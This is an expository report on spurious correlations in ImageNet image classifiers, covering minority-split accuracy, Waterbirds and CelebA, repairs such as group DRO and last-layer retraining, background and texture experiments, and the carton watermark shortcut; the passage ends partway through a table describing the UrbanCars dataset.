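# Spurious correlations in ImageNet classifiers and the minority splits that expose them

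## Shortcut features, groups and minority accuracy

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted by the noun for what each one shows. Most research on image classifiers uses a fixed part of it, the classification task of a yearly competition that began in 2010. In this task, a program has to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 classes (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The list of classes has stayed the same since 2012. The training set holds 1,281,167 images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and a separate validation set holds 50 per class. The organisers don't release the test set's labels, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation set, meaning the share of images for which the classifier's highest-scoring class matches the label.

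The organisers gathered the photographs by sending class names and their synonyms, in several languages, to image search engines. Paid workers then confirmed that the object was in the picture. Each image has one label, which doesn't describe the rest of the frame. Photographs of otters usually have water in them and photographs of butterflies usually have flowers, so a classifier can often get the right answer from the water or the flowers. Researchers test for this by dividing a class's images into those with the feature that usually appears with the object and those without it, and comparing accuracy on the two groups.

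### Why training picks up flowers

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches for the network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training images as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the network gives image $x_i$'s correct label $y_i$ a high probability, regardless of where in the image the evidence comes from. Suppose photographs with flowers are labeled monarch butterfly more often than photographs without. Unless its other features already determine the label, the network can then lower its average loss by slightly raising its monarch score whenever flowers are present, and gradient descent moves the weights in that direction.

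A feature $a$ is correlated with a class $c$ if its presence changes the probability of that class, so that $P(y=c\mid a)\neq P(y=c)$. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) divides these features into core features, which are always part of the object, and spurious features, which tend to appear alongside the object without being part of it, as fingers do with a band aid. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class, so no single list of spurious features works for all 1,000 classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of flowers, which are core for *daisy* and spurious for *monarch butterfly*. Water is spurious for *otter* but not for *lakeshore*.

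*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about choosing algorithms rather than classifying images, defines a spurious feature as one that during training carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but during deployment carries none. This definition doesn't mention objects, and it can disagree with the one that does. Flowers are not part of a butterfly, but they still predict butterflies in ImageNet's validation set, because those photographs came from the same kind of search as the training photographs. By the 2026 definition, flowers become spurious only where the correlation breaks. This report uses the object-based definition, as most of the ImageNet studies do. Under that definition, a classifier that stops using a spurious feature may lose accuracy on ordinary photographs.

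*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) proposes that memorisation explains why a network would rely on flowers even when the butterfly is also in view. A large network can fit every training image, if necessary by memorising the difficult ones. If it relies on the core feature, it has to memorise every image in which that feature is unclear, whereas relying on the spurious feature means memorising only the images that break the correlation. When those images are rare enough, relying on the spurious feature takes less memorising. In the paper's simulation, 90% of 3,000 training points followed the correlation, and the spurious signal was much less noisy than the core one. Large models had about 55% error on the worst-off group, against 28.5% for the best small model. When half the points broke the correlation,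 increasing model size did not worsen this error.

Two papers from 2026 add an explanation based on how fast networks learn different features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves, for a simplified model of training, that a network at first fits a frequent and strong spurious feature faster than the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves a related result in another simplified setting. How far these results apply to a network trained on a million photographs is an open question.

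### Groups, splits and gaps

A group is a pair $g=(y,a)$ of a label and an attribute: (*monarch butterfly*, flowers) is one group and (*monarch butterfly*, no flowers) another. Within a class, the majority split is the group that follows the usual correlation and the minority split is the group that breaks it. Write $n_g$ for the number of test images in group $g$ and $\hat y(x_i)$ for the classifier's answer to image $x_i$. Then

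$$\text{Acc}_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[\hat y(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{worst}}=\min_g \text{Acc}_g,\qquad \text{Gap}=\text{Acc}_{\text{maj}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{min}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the attribute is a matter of degree, such as how much water an image shows, one can rank the class's images and subtract the accuracy on the lowest-ranked from that on the highest-ranked. Wang and colleagues call this difference the spurious gap.

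Suppose a class has 50 validation images, 35 with the usual companion and 15 without it. The classifier gets 80% of the images with the companion right (28) and 20% of those without it (3). Overall accuracy is 31 out of 50, or 62%, and the gap between the groups is 60 percentage points. A reader who saw only the 62% might think the class was moderately hard, when the classifier does well on one group and fails on most of the other. Overall accuracy also depends on the size of each group. If the split were 45 to 5, the same group accuracies would give 74% overall, although the classifier would be no better on either group.

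With only 15 minority images, classifying one more or one fewer correctly changes the minority accuracy by almost 7 points, and the standard error of the gap in this example is about 12 points. A 60-point gap is much larger than that error, but a 15-point gap in a single class could be noise. Worst-group accuracy is even noisier. Over 1,000 classes with two groups each, the minimum would largely depend on which tiny group scored lowest by chance, so the average minority accuracy across classes is usually more informative.

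### Waterbirds and CelebA

The standard illustration is a data set that researchers built for the purpose. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either ocean and lake or bamboo and broadleaf forest. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background. That gives four groups among 4,795 training images:

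| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right but fail on every image in the two minority groups. A ResNet-50, a common image network, did better after standard training, with 97.3% average accuracy on the test set but only 60.0% on its worst group. It was close to perfect on the training images in every group, so it had fitted the 56 waterbirds on land without learning much that carried over to new ones.

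The test set puts half of each kind of bird on each background, which gives enough rare cases to measure. Sagawa and colleagues report an average of the group accuracies weighted by the training proportions, but not all papers do. Papers also differ in the worst-group accuracy they report for standard training, so a repair should be judged against the baseline in its own paper. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report 74.9%, while *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 64.9%.

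The companion data set, CelebA, consists of celebrity photographs labeled by hair color, blond or dark, with gender as the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and a model trained in the standard way classified 41.1% of images in that group correctly, compared with an average accuracy of 94.8%. The photographs are unaltered, unlike the images in Waterbirds, so the groups can differ in more than gender.

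Both data sets are still in use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses both among its four benchmarks. Some Waterbirds labels were wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a corrected version. Versions of Waterbirds also differ in their validation sets. The one in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) keeps the skew, which leaves 13 waterbirds on land for choosing settings.

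### Three repairs

Let $\hat p_g$ be the share of training images in group $g$ and $\hat L_g(\theta)$ the average loss within that group. Standard training minimises $\sum_g \hat p_g \hat L_g(\theta)$, where waterbirds on land have a weight of about 1%.

Reweighting with group-balanced weights multiplies each image's loss by $1/\hat p_g$. The shares cancel:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{rw}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))=\arg\min_\theta\sum_g \hat L_g(\theta)$$

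These weights make every group count equally, so one waterbird on land counts for as much as 62 landbirds on land. In the 35-to-15 class from the example above, a minority image would count 2.3 times as much as a majority image. The method is weak for large networks because they can drive the loss on every training image to nearly zero, and a loss of zero stays zero under any weight. In a 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with these weights. Error on the worst group was 25.6% for the narrowest network and above 60% for networks wide enough to fit every training image. For those wide networks, discarding majority images until the groups were equal in size worked much better than weighting.

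Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the sum with a maximum:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\max_g \hat L_g(\theta)$$

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step it draws an image from some group, multiplies that group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the image and $\eta$ is a step size, rescales the weights, and updates the network in proportion to $q_g$. Groups with high loss therefore gain weight during training. Fixed weights cannot adjust to the loss, so they may give too much weight to a small group that is easy or too little to a large group that is hard.

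Group DRO also stops helping when the training loss reaches zero. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as standard training, when the network fit the training set perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 86.7% by strongly penalizing large weights, and stopping training early had a similar effect. They also added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, because small groups do worse on new images than their training loss suggests. Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant.

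Last-layer retraining leaves most of the network alone. A classifier of this kind computes a list of features $\phi(x)$ from the image and then applies a linear layer $W$ to turn them into class scores. Kirichenko and colleagues first train the whole network in the standard way. They then discard $W$ and fit a new one on a small set $\hat D$ in which every group has the same number of images:

$$\hat W=\arg\min_W \frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat D}\ell(W\phi(x),y)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1$$

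The last term, with strength $\lambda$, pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The method can only work if $\phi$ already contains the core feature, and on Waterbirds it seems to. A network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test images reached 93.7% when the experimenters replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. So it had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in the final layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* lists the assumption that $\phi$ contains the core feature among the "tenuous assumptions" behind current methods, and it could well fail on other data.

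*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that retraining the last layer on held-out images with the same imbalance as the training set brought no improvement over standard training. The benefit of retraining therefore depends on the balance of the new data.

The table gives worst-group accuracies in percent. All three repairs cost some average accuracy on these two data sets.

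| Method | Group labels for fitting | Waterbirds | CelebA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 63.7 | 47.8 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group-balanced weights | All training images | 88.0 | 83.3 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | All training images | 91.4 | 88.9 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Standard training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining | Small held-out set | 92.9 | 88.3 | Kirichenko and colleagues |

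The figures for reweighting have held up: *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 87.6% and 84.3%.

None of the repairs needs to know the group of a new image at test time. Reweighting and group DRO need a group label for every training image, whereas last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the balanced set. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still sorts methods by the group labels they need, with another tier for methods that use none. The tiers are less distinct than they look because, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out, almost every method in this literature uses group-labelled images to choose its settings, even if it doesn't use them in training.

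ImageNet has no group labels, so someone has to add them by eye or with the help of another model, and some will be wrong. An experiment on CelebA suggests that imperfect labels still help. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO using "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the exact labels and 37.8% for standard training.

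## Backgrounds and textures

Researchers who edit photographs themselves don't need group labels. When they paste an object onto a different background, they break the usual correlation between the two and already know which group the new image belongs to. Researchers have used edited images to study background and surface texture, two cues that span hundreds of classes.

### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a data set called ImageNet-9 by merging part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They kept only images for which ImageNet supplies a rectangle marking the object, which left 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. They then made seven altered versions of the data set. Two use the rectangle to remove the object, and the other five use GrabCut, an algorithm that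 traces the object's outline.

| Version | Object | Background | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | Both cues together |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | Background, plus the size and position of the rectangle |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with pieces of background | Unchanged | Background |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | Background, plus the object's outline |
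| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | Object |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class | The effect of cutting and pasting |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class | Object, when the background carries no information |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From the next class in the list | Object, when the background always points to one wrong class |

Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on background-only images classified about 40% to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds contain a lot of information about the class. Comparing accuracy on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand indicates how much of that information an ordinary classifier uses. The table gives accuracies in percent for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on images from the nine classes.

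| Test version | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Mixed-Same minus Mixed-Rand | 6.0 | 14.3 |

The ImageNet-trained network lost about 20 points between Original and Mixed-Rand, but it had already lost 14 of them on Mixed-Same, where the background comes from the right class. Xiao and colleagues therefore attribute only the remaining 6 points to the background, and call this difference the background gap. Across all the networks they tested, this gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes.

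The 6-point estimate of the background effect is probably a little low. If Mixed-Rand draws its classes evenly, about one image in nine gets a background from its own class. The nine classes are also broad, so a background from the same class may not suit the object. For example, a car could be pasted onto the background of some other vehicle. Part of the 14-point loss may therefore also be a background effect, although the experiment can't separate that part from the damage done by pasting.

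It is not clear why training on ImageNet makes models rely less on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible explanations, the larger number of images and the finer classes, and found no support for either.

More accurate classifiers had smaller gaps. Among the five ImageNet-trained networks, the gap was 13.6 points for the one with the lowest ImageNet accuracy (67.9%) and 7.8 points for the one with the highest (80.0%). The more accurate network also classified more images correctly from the background alone (20.6% against 15.7%). A network can extract more information from backgrounds and still be harder to mislead with them, provided it also extracts more from the object.

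For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier answer with the background's class. That figure reflects the worst of many backgrounds tried on each object, and most mislead the classifier far less often. Even the most misleading insect background made it label only 52% of the other objects as insects. Xiao and colleagues also estimate that about 35% of images require the background for a correct answer, counting those the classifier got right in the original but wrong in the Mixed-Rand version. But the classifier can get the Mixed-Rand version wrong because the new background misleads it or the object was cut out crudely, even if the object alone would have been enough.

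The paper also tested training on Mixed-Rand images as a fix. Compared with training on the originals, this raised accuracy by 17.3 points on Mixed-Rand and 22.3 points on Mixed-Next. Accuracy then varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test versions that contain the object. However, training on Mixed-Rand lowered accuracy on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

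### Cats with elephant skin

Texture is harder to classify as a spurious feature than background is. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so its texture counts as a core feature, although a classifier that recognises elephants by their skin may be fragile.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) such as ResNet-50 rely more on texture or shape when the two conflict. They used style transfer, which gives one picture the surface patterns of another while roughly keeping the first picture's contours. A ResNet-50 gave an ordinary photograph of a cat a 71.1% probability of being a tabby. When style transfer gave the cat the texture of elephant skin, the network's top answer was Indian elephant, with a probability of 63.9%.

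The full experiment used 16 everyday categories, such as cat, bottle and truck. The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. Four ImageNet-trained networks had classified all of these correctly. The researchers combined them into 1,280 cue-conflict images. Human participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then picked a category. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated the share that matched the shape.

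| | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

These shares exclude every answer that matched neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were hard for both people and networks, so the excluded answers are a substantial part of the total.

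Stylized-ImageNet was made to test whether the training data caused the preference for texture. Each training photograph is redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicts the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images gave shape answers 81% of the time, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after standard training. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones brought that accuracy to 76.7%.

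Networks limited to small image patches provide supporting evidence. One limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet images, but for only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised images. Local detail is therefore enough for fairly high top-five accuracy on ImageNet, and style transfer destroys much of that detail.

### Does the experiment show a texture bias?

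Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this reading in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object to the forced choice between conflicting cues, and instead suppress shape, texture and color separately to measure how much humans and networks rely on each for recognition.

A cue-conflict experiment measures which cue determines the network's answer when two cues disagree, whereas a suppression experiment measures how much accuracy the network loses when a cue is suppressed. Suppose a network adds up the evidence in an image, and the shape in a cue-conflict image contributes 4.0 units for *cat* while the texture contributes 4.5 units for *elephant*. The network answers *elephant*, and if all its conflict images were like this, its texture share would be 100%. It might still recognise nearly every cat from shape alone if the texture were removed, because nothing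 would then outweigh the 4.0 units for *cat*.

| | Cue conflict | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Geirhos and colleagues | Burgert and colleagues |
| Manipulation | Shape of one object, texture of another | Weaken shape, texture or color, one at a time |
| Quantity | Share of answers that follow shape | Reliance on each cue |
| Reading of ImageNet-trained CNNs | Biased towards texture | Not biased towards texture |

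The definition of texture used in 2018 is also a problem. The texture pictures mostly showed skin or fur for animals, but for man-made objects they often showed many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a texture, as they define it, can contain small shapes. A network that classifies a cat made of little bottles as *bottle* may therefore have recognised a bottle by its shape. The small-patch networks don't resolve this ambiguity either, since a tiny patch can contain contour as well as surface.

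Suppressing texture makes an image unlike anything in the training set, so a network may fail on it because it is unfamiliar rather than because texture is missing. Geirhos and colleagues raised this problem about their own silhouettes and line drawings, on which networks did much worse than people, and turned to conflict images because of it. Testing people on the same suppressed images helps establish whether the images still contain enough information, but doesn't rule out unfamiliarity as the cause of a network's failure.

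The 2018 percentages still describe how those four networks classify images whose shape and texture conflict, but it would now be a mistake to cite them as evidence that the networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture.

### Refitting the last layer on edited images

Kirichenko and colleagues also applied their last-layer retraining to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, for both backgrounds and textures.

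The background experiments used new nine-class layers fitted to the network's fixed features. The baseline layer was trained on all 45,000 original training images of ImageNet-9, a second on Mixed-Rand images, and a third on equal numbers of both. The amount of Mixed-Rand data varied, up to the full 45,000 images. The test sets were ImageNet-9 itself, the same objects pasted onto paintings, and ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects.

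| Test images | Baseline accuracy | Change after refitting with Mixed-Rand images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Plotted only | Small drop when the mix includes originals |
| Mixed-Rand | 86% | Significant improvement |
| Only-FG | 92% | Significant improvement |
| Objects on paintings | Plotted only | Significant improvement |
| ImageNet-R | Plotted only | Small improvement with all 45,000 images |

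Kirichenko and colleagues show the refitted accuracies as curves but give exact figures for two other measures. Replacing the background with one of seven alternatives left the baseline's prediction unchanged 87.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the layer fitted on Mixed-Rand and 93.1% for the one fitted on the mixture. On Mixed-Rand test images, the share of predictions that matched the background's class fell from 14.8% for the baseline to 11.2% and 11.7% for the two refitted layers, respectively.

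The paper describes those last figures as predictions that match the background but not the object. That is hard to reconcile with the baseline's accuracy of 86%, which means only about 14% of its predictions are wrong in total. The figures may include images whose background comes from the object's own class, which would be about 11% of all images. If so, refitting removed nearly all the errors in which the model predicted the background's class, a better result than the raw percentages suggest.

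In the texture experiments, Kirichenko et al. refitted the full 1,000-class layer on Stylized-ImageNet, alone or together with ordinary ImageNet. The first version of their paper, from April 2022, also includes a control refitted only on ordinary ImageNet. ImageNet-C in the table contains ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as noise and blur.

| What was trained | Training images | Shape answers (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
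|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Ordinary | 21.4 | 76.0 | 39.8 |
| Whole network | Stylised | 81.4 | 60.3 | 38.1 |
| Whole network | Both | 34.7 | 74.6 | 45.7 |
| Last layer | Ordinary | 20.8 | 74.5 | 36.8 |
| Last layer | Stylised | 34.0 | 65.1 | 36.7 |
| Last layer | Both | 30.6 | 74.5 | 40.7 |

Refitting the network on both ordinary and stylised images lowers its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 1.5 points compared with the original. The control, refitted without stylised images, drops by the same amount, so the loss seems to come from the refitting procedure. Compared with the control, adding stylised images raises the shape share by about 10 points and accuracy on damaged photographs by about 4, without reducing accuracy on ordinary ones. Using stylised images alone lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by 9.4 points and doesn't improve it on damaged ones.

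The network that Geirhos and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary images after joint training gives shape answers only 20.5% of the time, about the same as a standard network, but it is more accurate on both ordinary and damaged photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues infer that the final layer largely determines how often a network gives shape answers, so a network may contain good shape features and still give texture answers. However, no refitted layer in their table came close to the 81.4% of the network trained entirely on stylised images, so the features matter as well.

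### Why edited images are a weaker test

The advantage of editing is that it changes the background but not the object. In natural photographs, an otter away from water may also be farther from the camera, partly hidden or in an unusual pose. But a pasted object can lose an ear or keep a fringe of the old scene, and its lighting and scale rarely match the new background. The 14-point loss on Mixed-Same suggests that these defects can matter more than the background's class.

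A plain background can also bias a classifier, since black surroundings are rare in photographs and could favor some classes. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) guards against this by placing cut-out objects on black, white, and random noise with a frequency spectrum typical of natural images.

Tests on edited images are particularly weak evidence for a repair that was itself trained on edited images. A last layer fitted on Mixed-Rand may learn to ignore backgrounds, but it may also learn to cope with ragged outlines, and either would raise its score on Mixed-Rand. The paintings test doesn't separate the two, because it uses the same kind of cut-out. The gain was small on ImageNet-R, which has no pasted objects. Kirichenko and colleagues reasonably attribute this to ImageNet-R differing from ordinary photographs mainly in ways other than background, but that leaves the experiment without a test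 on unedited photographs where background is the main difference, such as photographs of animals in unusual surroundings.

Pairing foregrounds and backgrounds at random also makes rare scenes far more common than they are in real photos. A fish is about as likely to appear against a background from a dog photo as against one from a fish photo. The background gap therefore measures how sensitive a classifier is to backgrounds, but it is a poor guide to the classifier's error rate on the photos people actually take.

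### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report that larger learning rates reduced reliance on backgrounds in ResNet-18, a small network, on ImageNet. The learning rate is an ordinary training setting that controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. To measure background reliance, they used a segmentation program to find the background and an attribution method to estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction.

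Their explanation resembles the reweighting described earlier, except that nobody sets the weights. Early in training, the network follows the spurious feature and gets the minority images wrong. A large learning rate makes its scores grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong. With two classes, a score margin $m$ and a scale $k$, the loss on a minority image relative to a majority image is

$$\frac{\log(1+e^{km})}{\log(1+e^{-km})}\approx km\,e^{km}$$

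If $m=2$ and 5% of the images break the correlation, those images account for 47% of the total loss at $k=1$ and 99% at $k=3$. The minority images then dominate the training step and push the network away from the spurious feature. Barsbey and colleagues found that the largest share of the loss these images reached during training strongly predicted accuracy on balanced test sets. The ImageNet evidence is less direct because it shows a smaller contribution from background pixels, which doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy on minority images.

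Background swapping has also become easier to automate. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, train a small network to mark which patches of an image belong to the object. A second network fills in the background where the object was. During training, the method resizes, shifts and rotates each object, then pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class. For Waterbirds, the marking network needed only 287 hand-labeled images.

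The method is most useful when the training set has no minority images at all. Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 minority images from Waterbirds and compared worst-group accuracy, in percent:

| Method | With minority images | Without minority images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Background swapping | More than 92 | 92.2 |

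When a group is empty, there are no images to reweight, but swapping creates the missing combinations. Kirichenko and colleagues list 91.4% for group DRO with the minority images included. The figure here is probably lower partly because Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy, without group labels, to decide when to stop training.

The quality of the filled-in background mattered little. Replacing the fill with the image's average color lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Missing parts of the object mattered much more, and accuracy fell sharply when the labels marked only patches entirely inside the bird, presumably because parts of the bird remained in the background. The method also places objects without checking whether they could plausibly stand there.

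The main tests do not use ImageNet. Waterbirds was made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so a method that trains on pasted birds has an advantage there. The other two benchmarks, one of dogs and one of vehicles, are synthetic. Swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2% on the vehicle benchmark and from 51.3% to 64.3% on the hardest version of the dog benchmark.

Roder and Schweighofer also tested large pretrained models without further training. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% on Waterbirds, lower than the ResNet-50's after standard training. On the hardest dog test, it scored 79.9%, higher than every method trained for the task. Qwen3-VL, a newer model that can follow written instructions about an image, reached 70.6% on Waterbirds when prompted to ignore the background and did much worse without that prompt.

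## The watermark on cartons, and shortcuts that occur together

Many training photographs in *carton*, ImageNet's class for cardboard boxes, have a Chinese watermark across the middle, naming a carton factory or someone to contact there. The watermark is a narrower cue than background or texture. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) computed saliency maps for a ResNet-50, which mark the pixels that most affect the network's answer. For the carton class, the maps highlighted the watermark.

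None of the 50 validation images of cartons has the watermark, so all of them belong to the minority split. The ResNet-50 classified 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all classes. That difference alone doesn't show that the missing watermark is the cause, because cartons could be hard to recognise anyway.

Li and colleagues present the watermark as their discovery, but *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) also credits *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019). The 2019 method makes a heat map for each image of a class, showing which pixels contributed to the answer, and then sorts the maps into clusters. A cluster far from the others suggests that the network recognises some images differently. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that this kind of analysis exposed VGG-16's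 reliance on the watermark. Carton photographs often have a web domain or timestamp in the bottom-right corner too, but the usual cropping removes it before the network receives the image.

### ImageNet-W

To test whether the watermark changes a classifier's answers, Li and colleagues added one to every image in the validation set. The transparent overlay runs across the centre and repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. They call the result ImageNet-W and use two measures:

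$$\text{Watermark gap}=\text{Acc}_{\text{ImageNet-W}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}$$

$$\text{Carton gap}=\text{Acc}^{\text{carton}}_{\text{ImageNet-W}}-\text{Acc}^{\text{carton}}_{\text{ImageNet}}$$

Both gaps are zero for a classifier that ignores watermarks. The ResNet-50 had a watermark gap of −26.7 points. Its carton gap was +40 points, because it recognised 24 of the 50 cartons without the watermark and 44 with it. Writing over a picture should make the object harder to recognise, so this increase is strong evidence that the network uses the watermark.

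The watermark gap is harder to interpret. The overlay raised the average probability of *carton* about a hundredfold, from 0.07% to about 7.6%, but accuracy fell by 26.7 points, so many of the new errors were probably predictions of other classes. Some of the loss may come from covering the object or from the presence of any writing. An overlay of the English word "shortcut" lowered accuracy by 6.4 points and raised accuracy on cartons by 8 points.

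Bykov and colleagues looked for other classes that respond to watermarks. They added random strings of digits or of Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters to 998 ImageNet images, then checked across 20 networks how well each class score separated the marked images from the clean ones. Chinese characters raised the scores for *monitor*, *broom*, *apron* and *safe*, none of which has an obvious connection with writing. The other scripts mostly affected classes such as *web site* and *book jacket*, where writing is expected. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters, though a sensitive score doesn't necessarily change the network's answer.

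The next table shows some of the 19 models that Li and colleagues tested. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and compares them with one another. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Watermark gap | Carton gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50 | Stylized-ImageNet | 60.1 | −17.3 | +52 |
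| RegNet | ImageNet | 80.8 | −14.1 | +32 |
| RegNet (SEER) | 1 billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | 83.3 | −6.5 | +18 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 |
| ViT-H (MAE) | ImageNet | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 |
| ViT-H (SWAG) | 3.6 billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | 88.5 | −3.1 | +18 |
| CLIP, ViT-L | OpenAI's 400 million captioned images | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP, ViT-H | LAION, 2 billion captioned images | 77.9 | −3.6 | +16 |
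| Average of all 19 | | 78.6 | −10.7 | +26.7 |

Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet lose much less accuracy overall than the ResNet-50, but their carton gaps are nearly as large. Models trained on more data have smaller carton gaps, although none reaches zero. CLIP has a carton gap even when used without training on ImageNet labels. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton photographs in LAION, a collection of captioned web images, which could explain CLIP's gap. Each validation carton counts for 2 points, so gaps of +12 and +16 differ by only two photographs.

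The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images has the largest carton gap. Style transfer can leave the watermark as visible as before or make it more visible.

### UrbanCars

Two spurious features are difficult to study together on ImageNet because it lacks group labels, so Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image has a car in the middle, a street or country road behind it, and a second object on the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

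In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the second object. The two matches are independent, so the shares multiply. With 4,000 training images per class, each class divides as follows:

| Background | Second object | Share | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Uncommon | Common | 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% | 190 |
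| Common | Uncommon | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% | 190 |
| Uncommon | Uncommon | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 10 |

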